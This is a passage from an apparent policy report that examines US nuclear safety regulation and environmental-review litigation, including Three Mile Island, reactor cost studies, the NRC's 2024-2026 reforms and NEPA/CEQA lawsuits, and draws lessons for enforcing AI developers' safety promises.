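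The word "reasonably" in ALARA allows for cost. In 1975 the NRC told designers of systems that limit a plant's radioactive releases to value each person-rem avoided at $1,000. One person-rem is the total dose when a thousand people each receive one millirem. A filter that cost $50,000 a year and prevented 10 person-rem a year would cost $5,000 per person-rem, so the utility could leave it out. But most applications of ALARA had no such clear cutoff, and a measure that was unreasonable one year could become reasonable once a neighbouring plant had adopted it.

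Regulators also had little to gain from resisting a new requirement. If a reactor melted down, Congress and the press would ask why the NRC hadn't acted. If a utility gave up on a reactor and burned coal instead, nobody would blame the NRC for deaths from the smoke, although coal kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power does. The FDA had a similar incentive with new drugs, because it drew less blame for deaths caused by delaying a drug than for deaths caused by a drug it had approved.

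### What the Three Mile Island inquiries found

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped from the reactor. When a light on the control panel went out, operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had signaled it to close. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

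President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate. It concluded that the equipment would have kept this a minor incident if people hadn't interfered with it. But it didn't put most of the blame on the operators, whose training, instructions and control room were all poor. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues in writing that this could cause a serious accident, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

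The Kemeny commission was very critical of the NRC. It found that some of the AEC's old promotional attitude had survived the split. It also thought regulators had concentrated on large, sudden failures, such as a burst main pipe, and paid too little attention to small ones that operators could make worse. That neglect was harder to excuse because a 1975 government study had rated this type of accident among the most probable, as Guerra and Khlaaf point out in their history of nuclear regulation for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. By 1979 the NRC had moved away from that study, partly because of gaps in the study's methods.

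Kemeny's commission warned that when rules become numerous and complicated enough, they can make plants less safe, because companies and inspectors start to treat compliance as safety. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, similarly concluded that the main problems were in management rather than hardware.

So the NRC had too many rules and was also too lax. It responded by pausing new licences and issuing hundreds of new requirements, covering areas from fire protection to backup cooling. Some of these, such as better training and clearer control panels, followed directly from the inquiries. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. No American commercial reactor has melted down since, but it's hard to know how much the NRC's new rules contributed to that.

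The accident itself did little measurable harm to the public. The containment building, which earlier rules had required, held in nearly all the radiation, and the two million people living within 50 miles received, on average, much less radiation than a chest X-ray delivers. People still dispute whether this shows that the existing rules were sufficient or that everyone had been lucky.

### How much of the cost was due to the rules?

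The best-known estimate is from Bernard Cohen, a physicist and supporter of nuclear power. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he wrote that tightening safety rules had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, on top of inflation. Large plants completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million, while plants of the same size completed in 1983 cost $1.7 billion on average. Consumer prices had risen by a factor of 2.2 over that period, so the real cost had grown to about four and a half times its earlier level, and Cohen blamed the rules for nearly all of the increase.

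Cohen did have some direct evidence. He reported that between the early and late 1970s, new requirements had increased the steel in a plant by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the cable by 36 percent. These increases are large but nowhere near fourfold, so most of the extra cost must have come from labour and delay. Rules caused some of that, but so did bad management, and Cohen's method can't separate the two. He argued that the same industry had managed well in 1970, which is a fair point, although it was building smaller and simpler plants then, and fewer at once.

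In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst and critic of nuclear power, compared 46 reactors completed between 1971 and 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, with 116 coal-fired units. After removing inflation and interest, he found that the cost of nuclear capacity had risen by 142 percent. The cost of coal capacity had risen by 68 percent, partly because of new pollution controls.

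Komanoff agreed with Cohen that safety rules had made reactors much more expensive, but he thought the rules were a reasonable response to the industry's growth. If the number of reactors doubles, regulators have to halve the risk from each one to keep the expected number of accidents the same. More reactors also meant more operating experience, which revealed problems that designers had missed. On this view, much of the tightening was overdue, and reactors had been cheap in the early 1970s partly because nobody yet knew about those problems.

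Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built instantly. Costs rose very steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and in some places and periods they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology doesn't inevitably become more expensive. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by Pielke, cites their figures for the United States, where overnight costs went from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some later plants.

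Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, told serious students of the subject to use other sources. They objected that the original paper hid what plants really cost by leaving out interest, ignored problems with the French data, and included misleading figures from early experimental and demonstration reactors. These are good reasons to doubt the original paper's claims about long-term trends, but they do less to weaken the argument that regulation was expensive. If rules caused delays, leaving out interest understates what those rules cost.

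Lovering and colleagues also found that reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, this group made up about a third of all American reactors.

Ted Nordhaus, one of the three, returned to the data in 2024 and drew a stronger conclusion. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he argues that costs rose in two steps rather than through a gradual accumulation of rules. The first step followed the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* ruling on environmental review, after which reactors cost about 25 percent more and took over two years longer. The second followed Three Mile Island. Regulators had rewritten their requirements both times. He adds that most of the expense was in the increasingly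 complex reactors themselves, not in the paperwork.

The timing is fairly good evidence that the rules mattered, but the figure of 2.8 probably overstates their effect. Of two reactors begun in 1972, a well-managed one might open in 1978 and count as a plant from before the accident, while a badly managed one might still be unfinished in 1979 and count as a plant from after it. The comparison therefore puts many of the worst projects in the post-accident group. Demand for electricity had also grown more slowly than utilities expected, so some deliberately slowed construction. Nordhaus accepts that labour costs, materials and a lack of standard designs all contributed. His co-author Jessica Lovering has emphasised standard designs more than regulatory reform.

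In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at MIT used data on 107 American plants and then traced the rise in costs to particular components and activities. They found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. MIT News also reported that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, although people would expect practice to make them cheaper.

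This study is the most careful of the group, and it is hard to reconcile with Cohen's figure. But it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause of higher costs, because rules can raise soft costs too. If every welded joint needs three signatures, the project needs more supervisors, and a crew that waits two weeks for a revised drawing still gets paid. A later plant also isn't really the same design if the requirements changed after the first one.

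Recent experience suggests that excessive regulation isn't the whole explanation. Georgia's two newest reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, began construction under a reformed system that approved most of the design in advance. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Their builders started with an unfinished design and few people who had built a reactor before. Earlier regulation could be blamed for the loss of skilled people, but that explanation relies on events forty years in the past.

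Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that safety rules raised costs substantially in the United States, but they disagree about how much. Cohen's estimate, a quadrupling, is the highest. Nobody has shown whether the rules as a whole were worth it, because that would require knowing how many accidents they prevented, and serious accidents are too rare to estimate this from the historical record.

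### A limit on backfitting

The NRC eventually limited its own power to demand changes to existing plants, known as backfits. A backfitting rule had existed since 1970 but had little effect, and in 1985 the commission replaced it with a much stricter one. Before ordering a backfit, the NRC must now show that the change would substantially increase safety and that this increase justifies the cost.

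Suppose that a $20 million improvement would cut a reactor's chance of a meltdown from one in 10,000 a year to one in 20,000, and that the plant has 30 years left to run. Over that time, the improvement would prevent 0.0015 meltdowns on average. If a meltdown did $10 billion of damage, the improvement would be worth $15 million, which is less than it costs, so the NRC shouldn't require it. At $20 billion of damage, it would be worth $30 million and the cost would be justified.

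The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in court and won in 1987. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the law requires "adequate protection" of the public, and that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what level is adequate. Once a plant has reached that level, the NRC may weigh costs before demanding anything more. The judges struck down the rule because it blurred this distinction. The NRC reissued it in 1988 with an explicit exception for adequate protection, and the same court upheld it the following year.

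The NRC must therefore enforce a minimum level of safety, called adequate protection, at any cost, and apply a cost test to changes that go beyond it. This is a sensible way to discourage false alarms, but much depends on where the minimum is set, which the law doesn't specify. The NRC can avoid the cost test by declaring that adequate protection requires a change, or avoid an expensive change by declaring that plants are already safe enough.

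The cost test can also stop worthwhile improvements. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended filters for the emergency vents of 31 American reactors with broadly similar containment designs. The staff's numerical estimates didn't justify the expense, but they thought other considerations did, such as uncertainty about the estimates. The commissioners ordered stronger vents but in 2015 dropped the proposal to require filters, and nobody can yet say whether that was a mistake.

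The rule came too late for most of the plants in the cost studies. It makes new requirements harder to add but doesn't oblige the NRC to remove old ones, so it slowed the tightening without reversing it.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress tried to change the NRC's incentives with the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The commission now has to regulate efficiently and avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society, which gives regulators their first official reason since 1974 to consider the benefits lost when a plant isn't built.

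President Trump went much further on May 23, 2025, with an executive order on reforming the NRC. It set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, which had previously taken several years, and required the commission to revise its regulations and reconsider ALARA. An earlier order had directed independent agencies to send their draft rules to the White House for review. In June 2025, Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson.

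The commission has since started several dozen rule changes, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Another large proposal in September would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, relax control room staffing rules and change earthquake requirements.

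The most controversial proposal would abolish ALARA. According to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026), the maximum doses would stay the same, but companies would no longer have a general duty to keep doses as far below them as they reasonably could. Instead, they would have to take specific precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that permitted doses could rise in some cases.

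The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year. Under the model behind ALARA, a year at that limit adds roughly a one in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer, and people who live near nuclear plants normally receive far less, so the danger to any one person is small. But the argument for the change would be more convincing if the commission had decided on the change through its own review of the science, without a presidential order that had already called the model unsound.

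Some changes were final by the autumn. In October the NRC allowed applicants to use test data from government demonstration reactors, though Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must still prove that their own design meets every requirement. In November it set deadlines for hearings at which outsiders contest a licence. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investor newsletter, says the evidence stage should now take about four months, down from nine or more in some cases. The commission also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC had refused to publish, and the committee's chairman supports the change. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate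 on new designs and the issues that matter most for safety.

Guerra and Khlaaf object to the whole programme. They argue that the White House has taken away the NRC's independence, and that the 18-month limit applies even to designs with no safety record. They also point out that international scientific bodies still support the radiation model behind ALARA, and that its critics have no well-tested replacement. The order requires the NRC to consult the Departments of Energy and Defense about radiation limits, and both departments want reactors quickly. So do AI companies, which have asked for five to fifty gigawatts of new power by 2028. Some have invested in the companies that would supply it. If Guerra and Khlaaf are right, the AI industry's demand for electricity is helping to weaken the regulator that people cite when they argue against regulating AI.

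The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, likewise said that Trump's orders had compromised the NRC's independence. Nieh rejected this in an interview reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026). He said the commission still makes its own decisions and won't approve an unsafe reactor to meet a deadline.

Many of the changes look reasonable, and reformers in both parties had wanted some of them for years. The way the government is making them is more worrying. A commissioner who knows that the president can dismiss him has a strong incentive to say yes, much as the AEC's leaders did. The NRC is also changing so many rules at once that if safety gets worse, investigators will struggle to tell which change caused it.

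### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many are about weapons and treaties, and only some are about domestic safety regulation. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

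The most important difference for ratcheting is who writes the requirements. The NRC imposed new rules on companies that hadn't agreed to them. California's Attorney General can't tighten requirements under SB 53, because developers write and revise their own frameworks. The European Commission and New York's new office are closer to the NRC, since they can impose their own requirements.

However, an enforcer with a veto over revisions could also create a ratchet, because a developer could always add a promise but would need permission to remove one. If the developer added four tests a year and the enforcer never let it drop any, it would be running 20 after five years, including some that its models had learned to recognise. Nuclear companies had to pay for the excess rules, but an AI developer could avoid further obligations by making no new promises, and more of the harm would then fall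 on the public.

Reactors also take far longer to build than AI models. Much of the cost of ratcheting came from changing requirements during decade-long projects, after billions of dollars had been spent. A developer trains a model in months and can often add safeguards afterwards, such as a new filter on a model already in use. A mistaken AI requirement would usually be cheaper to comply with than a mistaken nuclear one, and much quicker to reverse if the enforcer were willing.

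Some AI safeguards do resemble reactors, though, because they are hard to change once work has begun. Protecting a model from state-backed hackers may take years of work on buildings, hardware and staff, and a developer that had to change plans halfway would waste much of that work. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data can mean retraining the model. An enforcer should therefore be slower to change these requirements and try harder to get them right at the start.

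Komanoff's argument about growth applies more strongly to AI than it did to reactors. If a model's users increase from a million to a billion and each use is as risky as before, the expected harm increases a thousandfold. Some tightening would be necessary just to keep total harm the same, and calling it ratcheting would be misleading. New abilities have a similar effect, since a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may be useless for this year's.

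Excessive rules also probably couldn't do lasting damage to AI on the scale of nuclear power's decline. When utilities stopped ordering reactors, suppliers closed and experienced workers retired, so the industry couldn't recover quickly even after the rules became more stable. AI developers have plenty of customers and investors, and could resume a delayed project with the same staff. Those staff might also leave during a long halt, but nobody currently enforces AI safety promises strictly enough to cause one.

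Nuclear plant owners often make something close to a safety promise by giving the NRC written commitments. The backfit rule lets the NRC hold an owner to a commitment without meeting the rule's cost test. This seems right, since an owner who volunteered a commitment can't easily complain about the expense. But the exemption also gives owners a reason to be careful about what they volunteer, and the industry has guidelines for changing commitments that no longer make sense.

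The NRC also lets an owner change a plant or its procedures without permission unless the change would, among other things, increase the likelihood or the consequences of an accident by more than a minimal amount. The owner judges this first and keeps a record that inspectors can check later. A similar rule would let AI developers make routine improvements without permission and send dangerous changes to the enforcer. But AI developers would find it much harder to tell which changes would increase risk only minimally, because for most of the risks in their frameworks they have nothing comparable to nuclear engineers' decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail.

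## What has litigation over environmental review delayed or improved?

The NRC writes nuclear safety rules and enforces them itself. American environmental review relies much more on private plaintiffs for enforcement, and advocacy groups such as the Sierra Club have been suing over it for more than fifty years. Their lawsuits are some of the best evidence of what happens when outsiders can delay a decision by challenging how it was made.

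### A duty to study

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. If a project will significantly affect the environment, the agency in charge must first write an environmental impact statement. *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast* (Wedeking, 2025) quotes the Act's current wording, which requires the statement to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects and "a reasonable range of alternatives", and to consider any environmental harm from not going ahead. The agency publishes a draft, invites public comments and answers them in the final version.

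Most federal decisions need much less than this. Around 95 percent fall into categories that agencies have already judged harmless, known as categorical exclusions. When an agency isn't sure whether the effects will be significant, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. Fewer than 1 percent of decisions need a full statement, but they tend to be the biggest.

NEPA doesn't dictate what the agency decides. An agency can find that a highway would destroy a wetland, say so in its statement and approve the highway anyway. But if it never studied the wetland, opponents can sue, and a judge can stop the work until it does, even if the project is lawful in every other way.

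Congress probably didn't expect lawsuits over the statements. The Act doesn't mention them, and nobody in the congressional debates discussed whether judges would review the statements. The courts settled the question in 1971, in a case about a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The Atomic Energy Commission had always said it had no authority to consider a plant's general environmental effects. After NEPA passed, it told its staff to write an environmental report to accompany each licence application, but the board that granted licences could ignore the report unless somebody at the hearing objected. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the court thought these rules made a mockery of the Act.

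In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright held for the D.C. Circuit that the Act's goals were flexible and left agencies free to balance the environment against other things, but that its procedures set "a strict standard of compliance". A court would rarely overturn an agency's choice on the merits, but it had to overturn one reached without a proper study.

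The ruling identified a real breach, since a report can't inform a decision if nobody has to read it. It also gave opponents of any project a reason to search the study for gaps, even if their real objection was to the project. By March 1973, people had filed 363 lawsuits under the Act, and courts had issued 51 injunctions.

### How the threat of a lawsuit lengthens the paperwork

Judges usually accept what an agency says about an effect it has studied, but are much less forgiving if it left out an effect or an alternative. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, describe the result as a game of "cat and mouse". Opponents use the comment period to name things the agency hasn't studied, and the agency adds them because it can't predict which omission a judge will consider serious. Officials call this "litigation proofing". It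 could continue almost indefinitely, since every road has an unlimited number of possible alternatives.

Environmental impact statements have become much longer. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 of them, most under 15 pages. Between 2013 and 2018, final statements averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices, although federal guidance had set a normal limit of 150 pages in 1978. Some of the extra pages must reflect better science and newer environmental laws. But Bennon and Wilson cite a 2010 survey in which Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether a project needed a full statement.

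Defensive paperwork can make sense for each agency and still be wasteful overall. Suppose that plaintiffs sue over 28 of every 100 large projects and win about a quarter of the time, so seven projects lose in court. If each loss costs $50 million in delay, the average project faces an expected loss of about $3.5 million, and an agency might spend $2 million on extra studies to avoid most of it. If all 100 projects do this, they spend $200 million, including $144 million on the 72 projects that nobody sues over. Research that looked only at lawsuits would miss most of that cost. The rates of lawsuits and losses in this example are realistic, but the dollar figures are invented.

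The threat of a suit also leads to settlements. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a highway under the city centre, signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset the project's effects, largely to stay out of court. These agreements made up half of the project's total cost. In Los Angeles, opponents of the Century Freeway won an injunction in 1972, when the state had already cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979 and agreed, among other things, to build housing that it expected to cost $300 million. The freeway's original budget was $500 million. It opened in 1993 and cost about $2.2 billion.

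Inflation explains part of that increase, and some of the money paid for things people needed, such as homes to replace those the state had demolished. Settlements make it hard to tell how much of the money was well spent, because the parties negotiate in private and a group that can delay a project can ask for things that have little to do with the damage the project causes.

### Who sues, and how often do they win?

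The most cited figures come from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants less litigation over infrastructure. Its *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers 387 cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Nonprofits and similar groups brought 72 percent of the cases, and ten organisations brought about a third of that 72 percent. Agencies won about 80 percent of all the cases. On average, the appeal ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review.

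That last figure overstates the usual delay. It includes the months before anyone sued, and a developer can often keep building during a case unless a judge orders it to stop. Eric Biber, an environmental law specialist, writes in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* that cases that end in district court without an appeal tend to be quicker. The study left these cases out, so it overestimated how long lawsuits take and underestimated how many there are.

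The Breakthrough Institute's later, larger study, *The Procedural Hangover*, covered more than 1,400 cases and included district courts. The median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7 percent spent more than six years. Courts found a legal flaw and told the agency to fix its review in 26 percent of rulings.

Win rates prove very little, as Biber argues in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), although the institute treats the low success rate as a sign that many of the suits are frivolous. An agency that has made an obvious mistake will often settle or redo the work, and the case may never appear in a legal database. The cases that reach a ruling are those that both sides thought they might win, or that somebody wanted to fight for other reasons. Agencies also win most lawsuits of every kind. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and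 Race, 2019) found that they do only slightly better in NEPA cases than in other civil cases against the government.

Agencies win most of these cases, but a lawsuit can still harm a developer. If a court takes 19 months to reject a bad claim, the project is under threat for all that time, and lenders may refuse to fund construction until the case is over.

### Are lawsuits common or rare?

Ruple and Race reviewed data on 1,499 federal court opinions over 13 years and estimated that only one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation. Bennon and Wilson looked at 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found lawsuits against 100 of them, or 28 percent. Of these, 89 included a NEPA claim. The rate varied widely by project type.

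| Type of project | Projects in sample | Share with a lawsuit | Average years of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 |

Both studies can be correct, although NEPA's supporters quote the first and its critics quote the second. Ruple and Race's estimate includes all the routine decisions that nobody would bother to challenge. Agencies face a little over 100 NEPA lawsuits a year, and about 40 percent of court rulings concern full impact statements. In the 2010s agencies completed between 120 and 167 full statements a year. That works out to roughly one lawsuit for every three or four statements, close to Bennon and Wilson's result. This is only a rough check, because some projects attract several suits.

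One in 450 is the better figure for judging whether NEPA burdens the typical federal decision, but it is almost irrelevant to a company deciding whether to build a solar farm on federal land.

The solar and highway figures also suggest that developers can choose between delay from a long review and delay from a lawsuit. Private investors in a solar farm lose money every month they wait for a permit, so they have a reason to finish the review quickly and accept a higher risk of a lawsuit. A state highway department has less of its own money at stake and can spend nearly ten years making its study lawsuit-proof. Ruple and Race likewise found that impact statements that took longer to prepare were less likely to end up in court, and warned that faster reviews could backfire. The pattern doesn't prove that a longer review prevents lawsuits, because solar farms in the desert and highways near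 cities also have different opponents.

Litigation also isn't the main reason many projects are slow. By the autumn of 2022, at least four years after their statements were finished, only 47 percent of the 355 projects Bennon and Wilson studied were complete. Another 24 percent were under construction, 16 percent were still in planning and developers had cancelled the rest. Since most of the projects had never faced a lawsuit, something else must have held up many of them. Earlier research attributes delays to staff turnover and small budgets at the agencies, and large projects also have to wait for money, land and other permits. Projects with a lawsuit were more likely to be cancelled, but plaintiffs may have picked projects already in trouble.

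In *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, Fraas, Joiner and colleagues (2025) found that 12 of 32 solar projects and eight of 16 wind projects that completed a full environmental impact statement between 2009 and 2023 faced lawsuits. Solar and wind projects took an average of 41.2 months to get from approval to operation if they faced a lawsuit, and 40.9 months if they didn't.

The average is weak evidence that lawsuits cause no delay, because it combines two opposite results. Wind projects with a lawsuit took about 16 months longer than other wind projects, while solar projects with a lawsuit were about 15 months quicker than other solar projects. The solar result is probably due to plaintiffs suing over the projects that were most ready to go ahead, several of which finished construction before the appeals ended. The average also leaves out projects that never opened. Lawsuits helped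 to kill three and significantly delayed six more. Fraas and colleagues accept that their sample is too small for a proper statistical test.

### When the plaintiffs were right

In 2010 the government was hurrying to approve solar farms on federal land in time for them to qualify for stimulus money. One was the Imperial Valley project in southern California. The Quechan Tribe, whose ancestral sites lay on the land, sued. A federal judge halted the project because the government had probably not consulted the tribe in the way that a separate law on historic preservation requires. The developers sold the project a few weeks after the tribe said it would seek a permanent injunction. The new owner moved it to nearby farmland, where these objections didn't apply.

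This is about as good a result as litigation can produce. The suit exposed a real failure, the tribe protected its sites, and the region still got a solar farm. It worked partly because suitable land was available nearby.

Lawsuits over the rest of that rushed programme may have had a wider benefit. Opponents sued over 10 solar and three wind projects that the government had put on its fast track, and lost most of the cases. Fraas and colleagues found no new suits over the Bureau of Land Management's NEPA reviews of renewable projects between early 2014 and the end of 2023. Opponents may just have become discouraged, but the bureau and the developers may also have learned to consult tribes and local groups earlier and to avoid sensitive land. If so, a count of court rulings leaves out the improvements that the lawsuits brought to later projects nobody sued over, just as it leaves out the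 paperwork that the fear of lawsuits added to others.

Even a justified lawsuit can do harm. In 2012 the Forest Service finished its review of the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and set controlled fires on about 7,000 acres of northern California to reduce the risk of a large wildfire. Conservation Congress, an environmental group from Montana, sued in 2013, saying that the agency hadn't properly considered the threatened northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the agency had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and blocked the work. The judge lifted the injunction in March 2018 after the agency supplied more analysis. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, the largest fire in California's history burned the whole area.

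The Breakthrough Institute, the source of this account, thinks the plaintiffs probably did more damage to the owl's habitat than the Forest Service ever could have. That may be too harsh. The injunction lasted 13 months, and the fire came more than two years after it ended, so the lawsuit can't explain all of the delay. Thinning 7,000 acres might also have made little difference to a fire that burned over a million. But the case shows that a purely procedural ruling leaves out whether the work would help the owl, because the judge had to decide only whether the agency had studied the owl properly.

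### Party noise in Berkeley

California's own review law, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), also dates from 1970. It covers decisions by state and local governments, including permits for private buildings. It is stricter than NEPA because agencies must also reduce any significant harm where feasible.

In 2021 the University of California approved a plan to house about 1,100 students, along with more than 100 poor or formerly homeless people, at People's Park near its Berkeley campus. Students who live close to campus don't need to drive there, so the plan had a plausible environmental benefit. Two local groups sued. In February 2023 a state appeals court ruled that the university should have studied the noise from student parties and had not justified its failure to consider other sites.

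Few people would call noisy neighbours an environmental problem on a par with air pollution. The legislature changed the law that September so that noise from a building's residents no longer counts as an environmental effect of new housing. The state's Supreme Court then ruled for the university in June 2024. Correcting the error took nearly three years and a new statute, and most housing developers can't get the legislature to change the law.

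A suit over the Casa Diablo IV geothermal plant is harder to judge, because the plaintiff may have had mixed motives but found a real defect in the plant's environmental review. A labour organisation challenged the limits on air emissions in the plant's permit. Critics often accuse California's building unions of bringing such cases to win better terms for their members. But an appeals court agreed with the organisation and ordered the local air district to redo part of its review. According to Fraas and colleagues, the case and the new permit delayed the plant by about seven years, during which Californians went without its low-carbon electricity.

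### The correction

The Supreme Court changed direction in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil. The federal board that approves railways wrote more than 3,600 pages about the project's effects and approved it. The appeals court in Washington threw out the approval because the board had not said enough about the extra drilling and refining the line might cause.

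The justices unanimously reversed that decision. Writing for the majority, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on what a statement should contain, according to extracts in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. Agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells. Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review* reports that Kavanaugh also blamed earlier rulings for making nervous agencies write ever longer statements. The three liberal justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what others would do with the oil.

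The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* highlights another part of the ruling that could matter just as much. When a court finds a flaw in an environmental impact statement, it doesn't always have to cancel the approval while the agency does more work. An omission is therefore less likely to undo an approval, so agencies have less reason to study everything.

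It isn't clear how much has changed in practice. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The Cato Institute notes that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger, so any change would have to appear in how lower courts rule. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* counts 32 appeals court decisions that year. Agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six, which is no better than their record in the previous decade. But some of those rulings came before the Supreme Court's, and plaintiffs may respond to a tougher standard by bringing only their strongest cases. A better measure would be whether environmental impact statements get shorter, but that will take years to show.

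California went further and removed some projects from review. In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that exempt most new housing in built-up areas from CEQA, along with day-care centres, health clinics and some factories. An exemption gets rid of defensive paperwork because there's no study to challenge in court. Going without a study is sensible for a block of flats on an old car park but riskier for a factory that handles toxic chemicals. Environmental groups objected most strongly to the exemption for factories.

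Congress has mostly changed how agencies write their statements. A 2023 law set page limits and a two-year deadline, and it exempted one gas pipeline, the Mountain Valley Pipeline, from court review under any environmental law. Bennon and Wilson doubted that the general changes would achieve much, because Congress had left the courts' role largely unchanged. An agency that fears a lawsuit can meet a page limit by moving material into the appendices.

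The House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act in December 2025 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give plaintiffs 150 days to sue instead of the usual six years, and would make it harder for judges to block a project over a flawed study. Any permitting bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

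### What carries over to AI safety promises

Fear of lawsuits would affect AI developers too, even those that nobody sues, but it might make their documents shorter. NEPA requires an agency to discuss every important effect, so agencies write more to avoid being sued over an omission. A developer making voluntary promises can instead reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The same company could also face both pressures. The duty to assess systemic risks under the EU's AI Act is more like NEPA's. A developer worried about a fine might produce a 600-page risk assessment that tries to cover every danger anyone has raised, and still promise as little as possible about what it will do. An enforcer would struggle to find the few pages that mattered.

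Courts in AI cases would share the narrow view of the judge in the Smokey case. A judge deciding whether a developer skipped a promised test may never hear that the staff spent that time fixing a more serious weakness. NEPA at least makes agencies compare alternatives, whereas a safety promise usually covers one precaution and leaves out what the developer will give up to take it.

Delay alone would give plaintiffs much less leverage over an AI developer than over the backers of a dam or railway, unless they could get an early injunction. A dam or railway can't be moved, and its backers may need to borrow for years before it earns anything, so a lawsuit can hurt them even if it fails. An AI developer can release a model and earn money from it within weeks, and may have replaced it long before a 19-month case ends. This protects developers from weak claims, but it also means that a court could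 easily rule too late to stop a real breach.

Environmental review also has more possible plaintiffs than AI safety promises do. Hikers, neighbours and tribes can often show that a project on a particular piece of land will harm them, which gives them standing, but very few people could show that a missing safety test will harm them. For now, AI developers face a much narrower range of opponents than solar farm developers do.

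Legislators could change that quite easily. SB 53 requires a justification for a material change, and a new law that let any resident sue over an inadequate one would be very much like NEPA. A developer that wanted to replace a useless test might spend three months documenting every alternative it had considered while still relying on the old test.

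## What are plaintiffs asking courts to do about AI safety promises?

AI developers already face many lawsuits without such a law. In 2026, state attorneys general, nonprofits and subscribers sued them over how they handle their models' risks. The table lists the main cases, along with one complaint to a regulator. Only *Musk v. OpenAI* went to trial, and the rest are allegations that no court has yet tested.

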